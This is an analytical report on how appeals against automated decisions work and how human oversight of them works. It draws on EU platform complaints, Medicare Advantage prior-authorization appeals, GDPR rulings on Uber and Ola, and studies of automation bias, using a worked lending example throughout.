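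Stewart estimates that a testing system would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of deployment. The estimate is based partly on credit reporting, where about 4 per cent of American consumers with active credit dispute something on their reports each year, and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. But keeping old models available for testing is different from handling disputes, and case workers would cost extra. Stewart would therefore vary the right with the stakes. Applicants for credit, jobs and housing would get full access, while people who object to a recommendation or an advertisement would get only general statistics about the system.

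## How would an appeal have to work, and what happens when people use one?

Proof that a missed payment belongs to somebody else will help Ana only if a person who can change the refusal is required to review it. An appeal has several parts, and a deployer can make it ineffective by leaving out almost any of them.

### The parts of an appeal

The lender first has to tell Ana that it has refused her, that software made the decision, and that she can object. People cannot appeal a decision they never hear about. PPC Land describes the case of Jason, who had long been applying for social housing in the Netherlands but never received an invitation to view a home. A request for his data showed that software had got his income wrong and excluded him at the first stage. Ana also needs to know the lender's reasons. Otherwise, she may send proof of her steady job when the problem is a missed payment.

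The GDPR normally gives the lender a month to answer a request for an explanation, so if Ana had only two weeks to appeal, her time could run out before she knew what to argue. The lender also needs a deadline for answering her appeal, because otherwise it could block the appeal by not replying.

Suspending the decision during the appeal would make little difference to Ana, who is asking for money she doesn't yet have. It matters much more to someone who stands to lose a benefit, an account or a bed in a nursing home. For the drivers whose accounts Uber's software blocked, winning later would not have paid that month's rent. But if every appeal suspended the decision, a fraudster could keep working just by filing one. The rule should probably depend on which is harder to undo, enforcing a wrong decision or suspending a correct one.

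Ana then needs access to her file, so she can see the values the lender used, and a way to send new evidence. Without new evidence, a company can only review what it has already seen. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or provide supporting evidence. Meta, which owns both platforms, will now add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made this commitment binding and gave Meta four months to carry it out.

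The person who decides the appeal should not be the one who made or approved the first decision, and must have the authority to grant the loan. A call-centre worker who can only read out the refusal again is no substitute. (How well human or AI reviewers do this job is a separate question.)

A reviewer may decide the case again from the start or only check the first decision. Suppose Ana appeals a lender's refusal, and the reviewer only checks that the software applied the formula correctly to her file. The file shows two missed payments and the score is 516, so the refusal stands. A reviewer who decides the application again can ask whether both missed payments are Ana's and can also consider her rent record. This takes longer, though, and two reviewers may reach different results on similar files.

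Ana should get a reply with reasons. Without reasons, she can't tell whether anybody read her evidence or whether to take the matter further. Eder, Russo and colleagues point out in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that good reasons can encourage someone with a strong case to go to court and spare someone with a weak case the expense.

She also needs a remedy, because US credit law would allow a lender to accept that the payment was not hers, correct the record and leave the refusal in place.

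Finally, somebody outside the lender should be able to review the result of the internal appeal. Otherwise, the lender alone decides whether it made a mistake, and its staff have less reason to take the appeal seriously.

### Rules and standards

Legislators can specify these parts closely or leave most of them open. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, and classifies contestation procedures in two ways. The first is whether the law sets rules, such as fixed steps and deadlines, or a general standard that leaves the details to whoever runs the procedure. The second is whether the law mainly provides a procedure or also establishes a substantive right, meaning a legal claim to a certain result. The two distinctions produce four types, and existing laws fit them roughly as follows.

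| | Mainly a procedure | Also a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Complaints to online platforms in the EU | Disputes over US credit files, where the agency has 30 days and must delete what nobody can verify |
| Standards | The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision | The EU right to have search engines remove outdated links about oneself |

Ana would be best off with the top right-hand type. She could count the days until the deadline, and the lender would know that it had to remove the payment unless someone could verify it. The GDPR's right to contest covers far more kinds of decision, but its text doesn't specify the steps of the review or the test for winning. Deployers will tend to fill those gaps in whatever way costs them least. Rules also have a weakness, because a deployer can follow every step and still never reconsider anything.

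### Complaints to online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, created the largest system of appeals against partly automated decisions for which data are public. Users can appeal when a platform removes a post, suspends an account or declines to act on something a user has reported. Under Article 20, they can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after the decision. The platform must give reasons for its answer and may not leave the complaint to software alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body of their choice that a national regulator has certified. The platform normally pays for the procedure even if it wins.

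Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The blogger Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work* uses the largest platforms' official reports and finds a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, or 39.1 per cent. His count covers only platforms that disclosed their results, so the higher rate may not mean that users have become more successful. The platforms also compile these numbers themselves.

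Far fewer disputes go to bodies outside the platforms. The largest published set of results comes from Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Centre checks that a dispute is within its scope and asks the platform for the post. Its staff then decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any human rights standards the platform applies to those policies. Someone who thinks the policy itself is unfair therefore has little basis for an appeal. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favor without having seen it.

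Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them eligible, and took 65 days on average to decide a case.

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the post and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the post and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Users therefore formally won 88 per cent of the decisions, but in most of these the Centre had examined nothing. Among the posts it did examine, the overturn rate was 59 per cent. The problem is worst for people who have lost a whole account. More than 5,000 such disputes were eligible, but by the end of March 2026 the Centre had received enough material to review fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35 per cent of those, well below its average, so many of the users who won by default might have lost if the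 Centre had reviewed their cases.

A default decision does little for the user, because platforms only have to engage with the outside bodies in good faith and don't have to follow their recommendations. Appeals Centre Europe isn't consistently told what happens after its decisions, and frustrated users write to it every week. Some cases end well, though. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 after Facebook removed a blurred nude, and got the picture back in March.

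Another body, User Rights in Berlin, does track what platforms do. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that TikTok followed User Rights' recommendation on the content in almost 90 per cent of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in around 13 per cent. Complainants eventually got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok, 53 per cent against LinkedIn and under 7 per cent against Meta's platforms. The law is the same for all three companies, so most of the difference probably comes from how far each chooses to cooperate. Of the completed cases, 35.8 per cent ended early because the platform corrected its decision after seeing the user's explanation. Many of these users presumably needed only a first-stage appeal that let them explain themselves.

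Who should pay is in dispute. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) traces Article 21 to a laboratory game that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. Outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate in the game, where the outcome bound the platform and users paid a noticeable fee, refunded if they won. The final law made the outcome non-binding and the fee optional and nominal. All eleven certified bodies are now free for users, who can choose among them and would avoid one that charged. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards quantity over quality. They write from experience with a working group of platforms, which pay for the disputes, and User Rights earns its income from handling them, so both have a stake in the question. Still, nobody has tested the version of the system that Europe adopted.

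The fee question is one of five problem areas in the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in November 2026. The others are which decisions users can challenge, how platforms share information about a case, how they tell users that the outside bodies exist, and whether they implement the outcomes. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* reports that the Commission is collecting evidence on the whole Act until 22 January 2027 and aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027.

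### Appeals against refused medical care

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. More than half of the people it covers are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed monthly payment per member, so an insurer that pays for less care keeps more of that money. For expensive care, the plans require the patient's doctor or hospital to get approval first, which is called prior authorization. Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but the published figures don't show which refusals involved it, so they are evidence about appeals in general and only partly about automated decisions.

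The patient or the provider first appeals to the plan. If the plan upholds its refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, so patients do not have to find the second stage themselves.

The health policy organisation KFF analysed insurers' data for 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and found 4.1 million full or partial refusals. Patients and providers appealed 11.5 per cent of these, and plans fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings together results from the inspector general of the US health department on three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

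| Care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | All refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% |

The share of appeals won varies enormously, but in every row at least 80 per cent of refusals stayed in place.

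A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the information the insurer had, because the appeal may have supplied a missing document. KFF also suggests that insurers may give in because losing before the independent reviewer would lower a plan's public quality rating. If so, outside review is working as it should, by giving insurers a reason to take the internal appeal seriously. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports newer figures that fit this explanation. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 and 43 per cent in two other kinds of coverage without automatic outside review, though those markets differ in other ways too. The 67 per cent covers only non-urgent requests to six insurers, so it doesn't show a fall from 80.7 per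 cent.

Patients lose time even when they win an appeal. Those who appealed a refusal to cover nursing-facility care waited around six days for an answer, and 17 per cent waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. Many wait in hospital, where they may have to pay a daily charge.

Winning an appeal may not settle the matter either. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) quotes the head of a nursing-home chain who helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". He has a financial interest in longer stays, but his account shows that an appeal is a weak remedy if the insurer can issue a new refusal soon after losing, because the patient then has to win every appeal to keep coverage.

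### The overturn rate is not the error rate

The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, can be very different from the share of original decisions that were wrong, though people often treat the two as the same. Suppose Ana's lender refuses 10,000 applicants and is wrong about 800 of them, or 8%. If 200 people appeal, 120 of whom deserved the loan, and the reviewers get every case right, the overturn rate is 60%.

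| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Appeals won | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Refusals that stand | 680 | 9,200 | 9,880 |

The overturn rate is 120 out of 200 appeals, or 60 per cent. The error rate is 800 out of 10,000 refusals, or 8 per cent. A newspaper that reported the overturn rate as the error rate would make the lender look more than seven times as careless as it is. The lender could mislead people the other way by saying that it reversed only 1.2 per cent of its refusals. It could also truthfully say that it corrected every wrong refusal that was appealed, although the 680 wrongly refused people who did not appeal still have no loan.

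The overturn rate depends on who appeals as well as on how many decisions were wrong. In this example, 15 per cent of the wrongly refused people appealed, but less than 1 per cent of the others did. The same appeals would have produced the same overturn rate whether the lender had made only those 120 mistakes or 5,000.

Appeal figures set limits on the error rate if every reversal corrected a real error and every refusal upheld on appeal was right. For nursing facilities, insurers reversed 17.1 per cent of all refusals, so the error rate was between 17.1 per cent, if every unappealed refusal was correct, and 99.1 per cent, if every one was wrong. This range is too wide to be much use, and only a check of unappealed cases could narrow it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that insurers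 initially refused some patients care they needed, but says only that the overturn rate "raises concerns" about the refusals nobody appealed.

In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the tool overrode doctors and cut off nursing care too early. According to DistilINFO, they also claim that it has a 90 per cent error rate, because insurers or reviewers reversed nine in ten of the refusals that were appealed. This treats an overturn rate as an error rate. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how often the tool was wrong about people who didn't appeal.

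The company calls claims that naviHealth is used to make coverage decisions "false", as Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports. No court has decided who is right. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents, and a filing in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026) shows that the case was still going in August. In the inspector general's review, which is separate from the lawsuit, naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent where insurers did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals on appeal. These figures are a good reason to investigate naviHealth, but they don't show what part the software played.

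### Who appeals and who doesn't

Nearly two in five of the 1,480 residents surveyed by the Dutch data protection authority did not know they had a right to human intervention, which helps to explain why so many decisions go unchallenged. But 81 per cent knew they could have their data corrected or deleted, PPC Land reports. Digital skill didn't seem to help, since 40 per cent of the most digitally skilled respondents wrongly believed they had no right to human intervention. And 37 per cent of all respondents believed in a right the researchers had made up, the right "not to be treated by a computer".

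Nineteen per cent remembered an organisation making a decision against them that it could not explain, such as refusing a loan or blocking an account. Of these, 44 per cent complained to the organisation, 5 per cent went to the authority and 39 per cent did not complain. Among those who did not complain, 31 per cent didn't know they could, 27 per cent didn't know where or how, and 18 per cent saw no point. A further 20 per cent did not think the matter serious enough, which is the only one of these reasons that suggests little was at stake.

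These percentages are rough. About 280 people had experienced such a decision, and some of those decisions may not have been automated. Only 15 per cent of the panel members who received the questionnaire completed it. People who join a citizens' panel and finish a survey about algorithms probably know their rights better than most, so true awareness may be lower.

Having help seems to matter a great deal to whether people appeal. In Medicare Advantage, hospitals and nursing homes can appeal for their patients, and they have staff who know the procedure and a bill they want paid. The Medicare Rights Center, which runs a helpline, hears from people who don't know how to begin and from others who cannot wait for an answer. Appeals Centre Europe had its busiest month on record after strong engagement from user groups. The share of refusals that are appealed also varies between insurers, from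 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS in 2024. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so the provider that would normally appeal often belongs to the same organisation as the insurer. This may explain more of the gap than any difference in how determined the members are.

If Ana has a friend who works in a bank, she may well be among the 120 who appeal and win. Otherwise she is more likely to be among the 680.

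### Do appeals make people feel fairly treated?

Since people also value being heard, researchers have tested whether an appeal makes them judge an automated system to be fairer, with mixed results.

*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media moderation that compared several appeal designs with having no appeal. None of the designs led participants to rate the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or to feel more in control. One possible reason is that many participants used their appeals to object to more than the decision itself, for example to the platform's inconsistency or its use of automation, and reviewing one post again cannot settle those complaints.

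Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a more positive result among 267 people who considered a loan application like Ana's. The chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect on its own. The two studies concern different decisions and measured fairness differently, so they don't contradict each other. People may also be readier to believe that a lender will reconsider than that Facebook will.

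Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between review procedures that differed in who reviewed the decision, how, and how fast. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They judged a review's fairness partly by how likely they were to win.

None of this shows that an appeal works, because people who judge a procedure from a description can't know whether anybody reads the appeals. A deployer could earn their approval with a procedure that never changed a result. People can also be angry about a procedure that rules in their favor. Most of the users who write angrily to Appeals Centre Europe have won, but their accounts are still closed.

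### Appeals written with AI

Writing an appeal used to take an evening and some confidence with official language, but a chatbot can now read a refusal letter and draft a reply in minutes. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health do this for refused medical care in the United States. Such tools could help the people in the Dutch survey who did not know how to complain, but not those who never thought of asking.

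It is hard to say how much this has changed so far. The Medicare data show how many appeals people made, but not how they wrote them. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, but it had already reached about 11 per cent in 2021, before chatbots were in common use. Any surge must therefore have come after 2024. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but by then it had begun to cover Instagram and suspended accounts, which would explain much of the increase.

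In the worked example, suppose AI raises the number of appeals from 200 to 2,000 and the number of people appealing who were wrongly refused from 120 to 480, and the reviewers still get every case right.

| | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 | 2,000 |
| Errors corrected | 120 | 480 |
| Overturn rate | 60% | 24% |
| Errors that stand | 680 | 320 |
| Cost at $20 a review | $4,000 | $40,000 |
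| Cost per corrected error | $33 | $83 |

The lender's first decisions are exactly as accurate as before, and 360 more people get the loans they deserve. But the overturn rate falls by more than half, and the lender may complain that it gets too many bad appeals. Each extra correction costs $100, so if a wrongful refusal does $1,000 of harm, the extra reviews are well worth paying for. The result would be worse if AI mainly helped people with hopeless cases, or if the drafts contained invented facts that reviewers had to check.

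The appeal process would also get worse if the lender hired no more reviewers. A team that can review 200 appeals a month would need ten months for 2,000, and Ana would wait in the same queue as everyone else even though the mistake in her case is simple and provable. The lender might then be tempted to use software to review these software-written appeals.

Deployers can discourage weak appeals in other ways. The DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop handling complaints from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones. This stops a persistent individual but not thousands of people who each send one poor appeal. A fee that is refunded to people who win, of the kind Fiala and Husovec tested, would also discourage them. With a fee of five euros, someone with a 90 per cent chance of winning would lose 50 cents on average, and someone with a 10 per cent chance would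 lose 4.50. But this works only if people can judge their chances, which they often can't without good reasons for the decision. Somebody who has just lost a benefit may not have five euros to spare, so a fair scheme would have to exempt them.

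## Does a human in the process make the decision accountable?

Organisations that use software to make decisions about people often answer critics by pointing to a "human in the loop". The phrase covers three jobs. Managers direct the system. At Ana's lender, they chose the model, set the threshold at 540 and can switch the software off. A credit officer may check the system's outputs before they take effect, for instance by reading every refusal before the letter goes out. Another officer may review the decisions that applicants contest.

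Only the reviewer hears from Ana. The managers see totals and probably never open her file. The officer who checks refusals sees the file but has no reason to doubt the missed payment wrongly recorded as hers.

### Control and accountability

An organisation can have control over its system without giving people the accountability it owes them. Suppose the lender's managers watch the model daily and override any score they distrust, but throw away every letter from a refused applicant. They have excellent control over the model, but Ana gets nothing from it. Uber came close to this with four drivers whose accounts it closed for alleged fraud. The company could have reopened any of the accounts, but BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that it gave three of the drivers no specifics about the alleged fraud and told all four that the decision was final.

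An organisation can also be accountable for a system without having much control over it. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer whether or not anyone at the airline could have predicted it. A lender that buys its scores from a supplier and cannot alter them could still explain them to Ana, apologise for a mistake and compensate her.

An appeal needs a reviewer who can both recognise an error and correct it. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which consulted on draft guidance in March 2025, gives an example in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). A manager receives an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that it is about the wrong person, but nobody has explained to the manager how to correct the system. The employee could complain, convince the manager and still have the alert on record.

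Experts can also be involved in a process without having the power to change its decisions. In 2020 the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. An appeal is meaningless if the people hearing it lack that power, however well they understand the problem.

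### What the law counts as real involvement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mostly about control. It requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee, and it now applies from December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

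Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests, but someone can know about a bias and still have it. An overseer at Ana's lender could also meet every requirement on the list without ever hearing from her.

Under the GDPR, a person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is real. EU guidelines quoted in the AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* say an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having staff routinely apply automatic profiles without influencing the result. The AP published its final guidance on real involvement on 23 July 2025. As summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the AP expects case assessors to look beyond the algorithm's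 inputs and to have enough knowledge of AI, manageable workloads and real authority to override the algorithm. It also expects the organisation to monitor how often they override it.

The March draft gives two examples of why it matters to look beyond the inputs. In one, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as a poor performer for clocking in late, and a human assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In the other, an algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. Ana's six years of rent payments are also relevant information that the inputs leave out. If the officer may consider only the four features in the formula, the check can catch little beyond arithmetic errors.

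Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes California's three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision on that basis. A business can document training and authority fairly easily. Proving that a reviewer really analysed a file is harder, and the test sets no minimum time for doing so.

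Under these tests, better human oversight can leave a person with fewer rights. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) confirms that a decision with significant human involvement does not fall under Article 22. California's regulations likewise stop applying when a qualified person really decides. A lender that gives its officers time and authority improves its control, but Ana may lose her right to contest the result. She could still use the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, but a rejected job applicant could not. The assumption behind the tests is that a person who is properly involved will get the decision right, or at least that an ordinary human decision needs no special appeal.

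### One review process, two verdicts

Uber's dispute with the four drivers shows how hard it is to tell real human involvement from the appearance of it. Software applied dozens of rules to look for fraud, and a specialist team in Kraków then investigated. Internal protocols required the team to consider other facts besides the software's signal, and two members had to agree before Uber closed a driver's account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of this process as "meaningful human intervention", the law firm De Clercq reports.

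In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, nothing showed that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible.

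The lower court relied on Uber's description of its process, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the process had made a difference. The appeal court's approach seems clearly better, since the company, not the driver, holds the records. The interview mattered because it was the only step in which somebody could learn a fact that the software and the protocols had missed. But a company could stage interviews too, so a court should probably ask whether they ever change the outcome.

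The drivers' case against the ride-hailing company Ola raised the different problem that some automated steps may seem too small to count. The lower court found that the drivers had not proved that Ola's earnings profiles, trip assignment or detection of irregularities had a significant effect on them, but it treated automatic penalties and deductions differently (EU Law Analysis (2021)). On appeal, Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it, according to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers*.

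These rulings gave the drivers only a partial victory. Metikoš points out that the appeal court limited the right to information about a system's logic to decisions that software makes alone, whereas in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request about a partly automated decision. Enforcement was also slow. By October 2023, Uber still had not given two drivers, from Britain and Portugal, the transparency the court had ordered. WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023) reports a penalty of €4,000 a day, so the total represents 146 days of non-compliance.

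### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

There is a good deal of evidence that people don't reliably correct bad outputs, which makes the legal tests matter more. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, at every level of experience. Walter (2023) cites a 2022 online laboratory experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations.

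Evidence from real workplaces is harder to interpret. From 2017, police officers in Durham, in northern England, used a tool called HART to help judge whether suspects would reoffend. The officers had the final say but often followed the tool. They may have deferred to it, or it may have been right, and the rate of agreement is not enough to tell which.

An experiment can separate the two, because the researchers control the quality of the advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make 12 choices each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. About a third of the professionals chose alone, about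 a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and about a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

The professionals had more help than most overseers get. The researchers told them which kind of AI they were using, and warned those using the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also used weights from LIME to show how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so an overseer could see, for example, that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman.

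The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, in about 55 per cent of choices. They would have matched the advice half the time by chance, so they were hardly obeying blindly, but regulators should worry that they resisted good and bad advice equally. Some also rejected the fair AI's suggestions in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred. Its advice reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, as German and Italian professionals still tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

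The professionals earned more if the person they chose performed well, and the generic loan model was more accurate than the fair one, at 92 per cent against 85 on the researchers' figures. Some of them may therefore have followed the generic model because it paid better. This makes the experiment a weaker test of automation bias, though perhaps more like the conditions in a bank. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

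### Time, fear and the order of the screen

Reviewers may also fail to intervene simply because they lack time. The AP's draft quotes research on people who moderated posts for a large social network after an algorithm had flagged them, typically with a few seconds for each post. The AP sets no ideal time, because the time needed depends on the decision. If Ana's lender gave an officer 200 refusals to check in a seven-hour day, the officer would have about two minutes for each, with no breaks. That is long enough to see that the score is below 540, but not to call a credit agency about a payment.

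Overseers may also have good reasons not to challenge a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories, and advisers had formal authority to change the result. Heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines often stopped them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The AP adds that a handbook told staff the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct categories because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely went against the software. Agreeing with it was always safer because it required no explanation. An employer could reduce this incentive by asking advisers for reasons whether they agree with the software or override it.

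Even the layout of a screen can influence a decision. People tend to hold on to the first thing they see, so an officer who opens a file marked "high risk" in red will read the rest differently. The AP suggests having assessors make some decisions before they see the algorithm's output, and mixing in randomly chosen cases the algorithm did not select. It also warns about the opposite fault of distrusting software that is known to be more accurate than people.

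The override rate alone doesn't show how well an organisation's checkers perform. Suppose a lender's officer checks 1,000 refusals and reverses 20. The officer may have caught every error if only 20 refusals were wrong, but missed at least 60 if 80 were. The AP recommends testing checkers through "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately feeds in misleading data or outputs. Say the lender adds 50 refusals known to be wrong and the officer reverses 10 of them. This suggests the officer catches about 20 per cent of errors, although with so few test cases the true figure could plausibly be from 11 to 33 per cent. At 20 per cent, the officer would miss 64 of 80 real errors.

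Adding a second checker helps only to a limited extent. If two officers each catch 20 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. But two officers who read the same score on the same screen will often miss the same errors, so the combined figure may be lower. This is a reason to be cautious about arrangements like Uber's two-person rule.

### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

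In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect. The policies then do harm by making faulty or controversial software look legitimate and letting agencies and suppliers avoid answering for it. For example, an agency can adopt a risk tool that is too unreliable to run alone by having an official sign the results.

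Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead. According to the AP's draft, Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, warned at an EDPS event in 2024 that human intervention can act as a "band-aid" on a process that is already broken.

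Regulators now accept much of the diagnosis, but they treat it as a design problem. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its developers have fixed it. For systems in use, it recommends a maximum workload per shift, planted errors, and authority for staff to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. These measures are sensible, but the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and an institution could meet most of its items without knowing whether its overseers catch errors. Walter proposes a stricter rule, closer to Green's, that would allow human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

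The Amsterdam rulings also support requiring meaningful human involvement. Uber's review may have been a façade, but three drivers could make the company defend it in court, and they won, only because the law required meaningful involvement. Green could fairly object that the cases took years and helped only the people who sued.

Green's argument is also stronger against routine checking than against appeals. Gaudeul and colleagues distinguish between reviewing an AI system's suggestions before anyone acts on them and reviewing its decisions on appeal, and their experiment tested only the first. An officer who checks routine refusals has the same data as the software and hears from nobody. On appeal, someone points the reviewer to a particular mistake, often with new evidence. The many reversals in Medicare Advantage at least show that organisations do change decisions when somebody objects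 and the organisation has a reason to listen. A deployer with little money for human review would probably do better to spend it on appeals than on having someone glance at every output.

### The person nearest the machine

Oversight can also move blame onto the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

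One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly in charge of a confusing situation, lost control of the aircraft. Automation contributed to their error by leaving them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then returning control to them when the sensors failed. The EDPS describes a similar problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little information and training to override it reliably, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

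In an office, the crumple zone is likely to be a junior employee. Suppose a newspaper reports that Ana's lender refused hundreds of people because of mixed-up credit files. The lender could truthfully reply that a credit officer approved every refusal. But the officer had two minutes per file, could not see the credit agency's records, and did not choose the model. Under Bovens's definition, an accountable actor may face consequences, but here they would fall on someone who could not have prevented the harm.

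The AP therefore wants the organisation to keep responsibility for the outcome. Its draft recommends that assessors should not be punished for a mistake when they go against the algorithm, but adds that they may still face consequences for incorrect decisions. These two cases are hard to tell apart. A reasonable test is whether the assessor had the information, time and authority to decide differently. An assessor who had all three and approved refusals unread bears some responsibility. If any of them was missing, the people who designed the job should be held responsible. The EDPS checklist calls for investigating root causes after a failure, under the heading of systemic reviews rather than "scapegoating".

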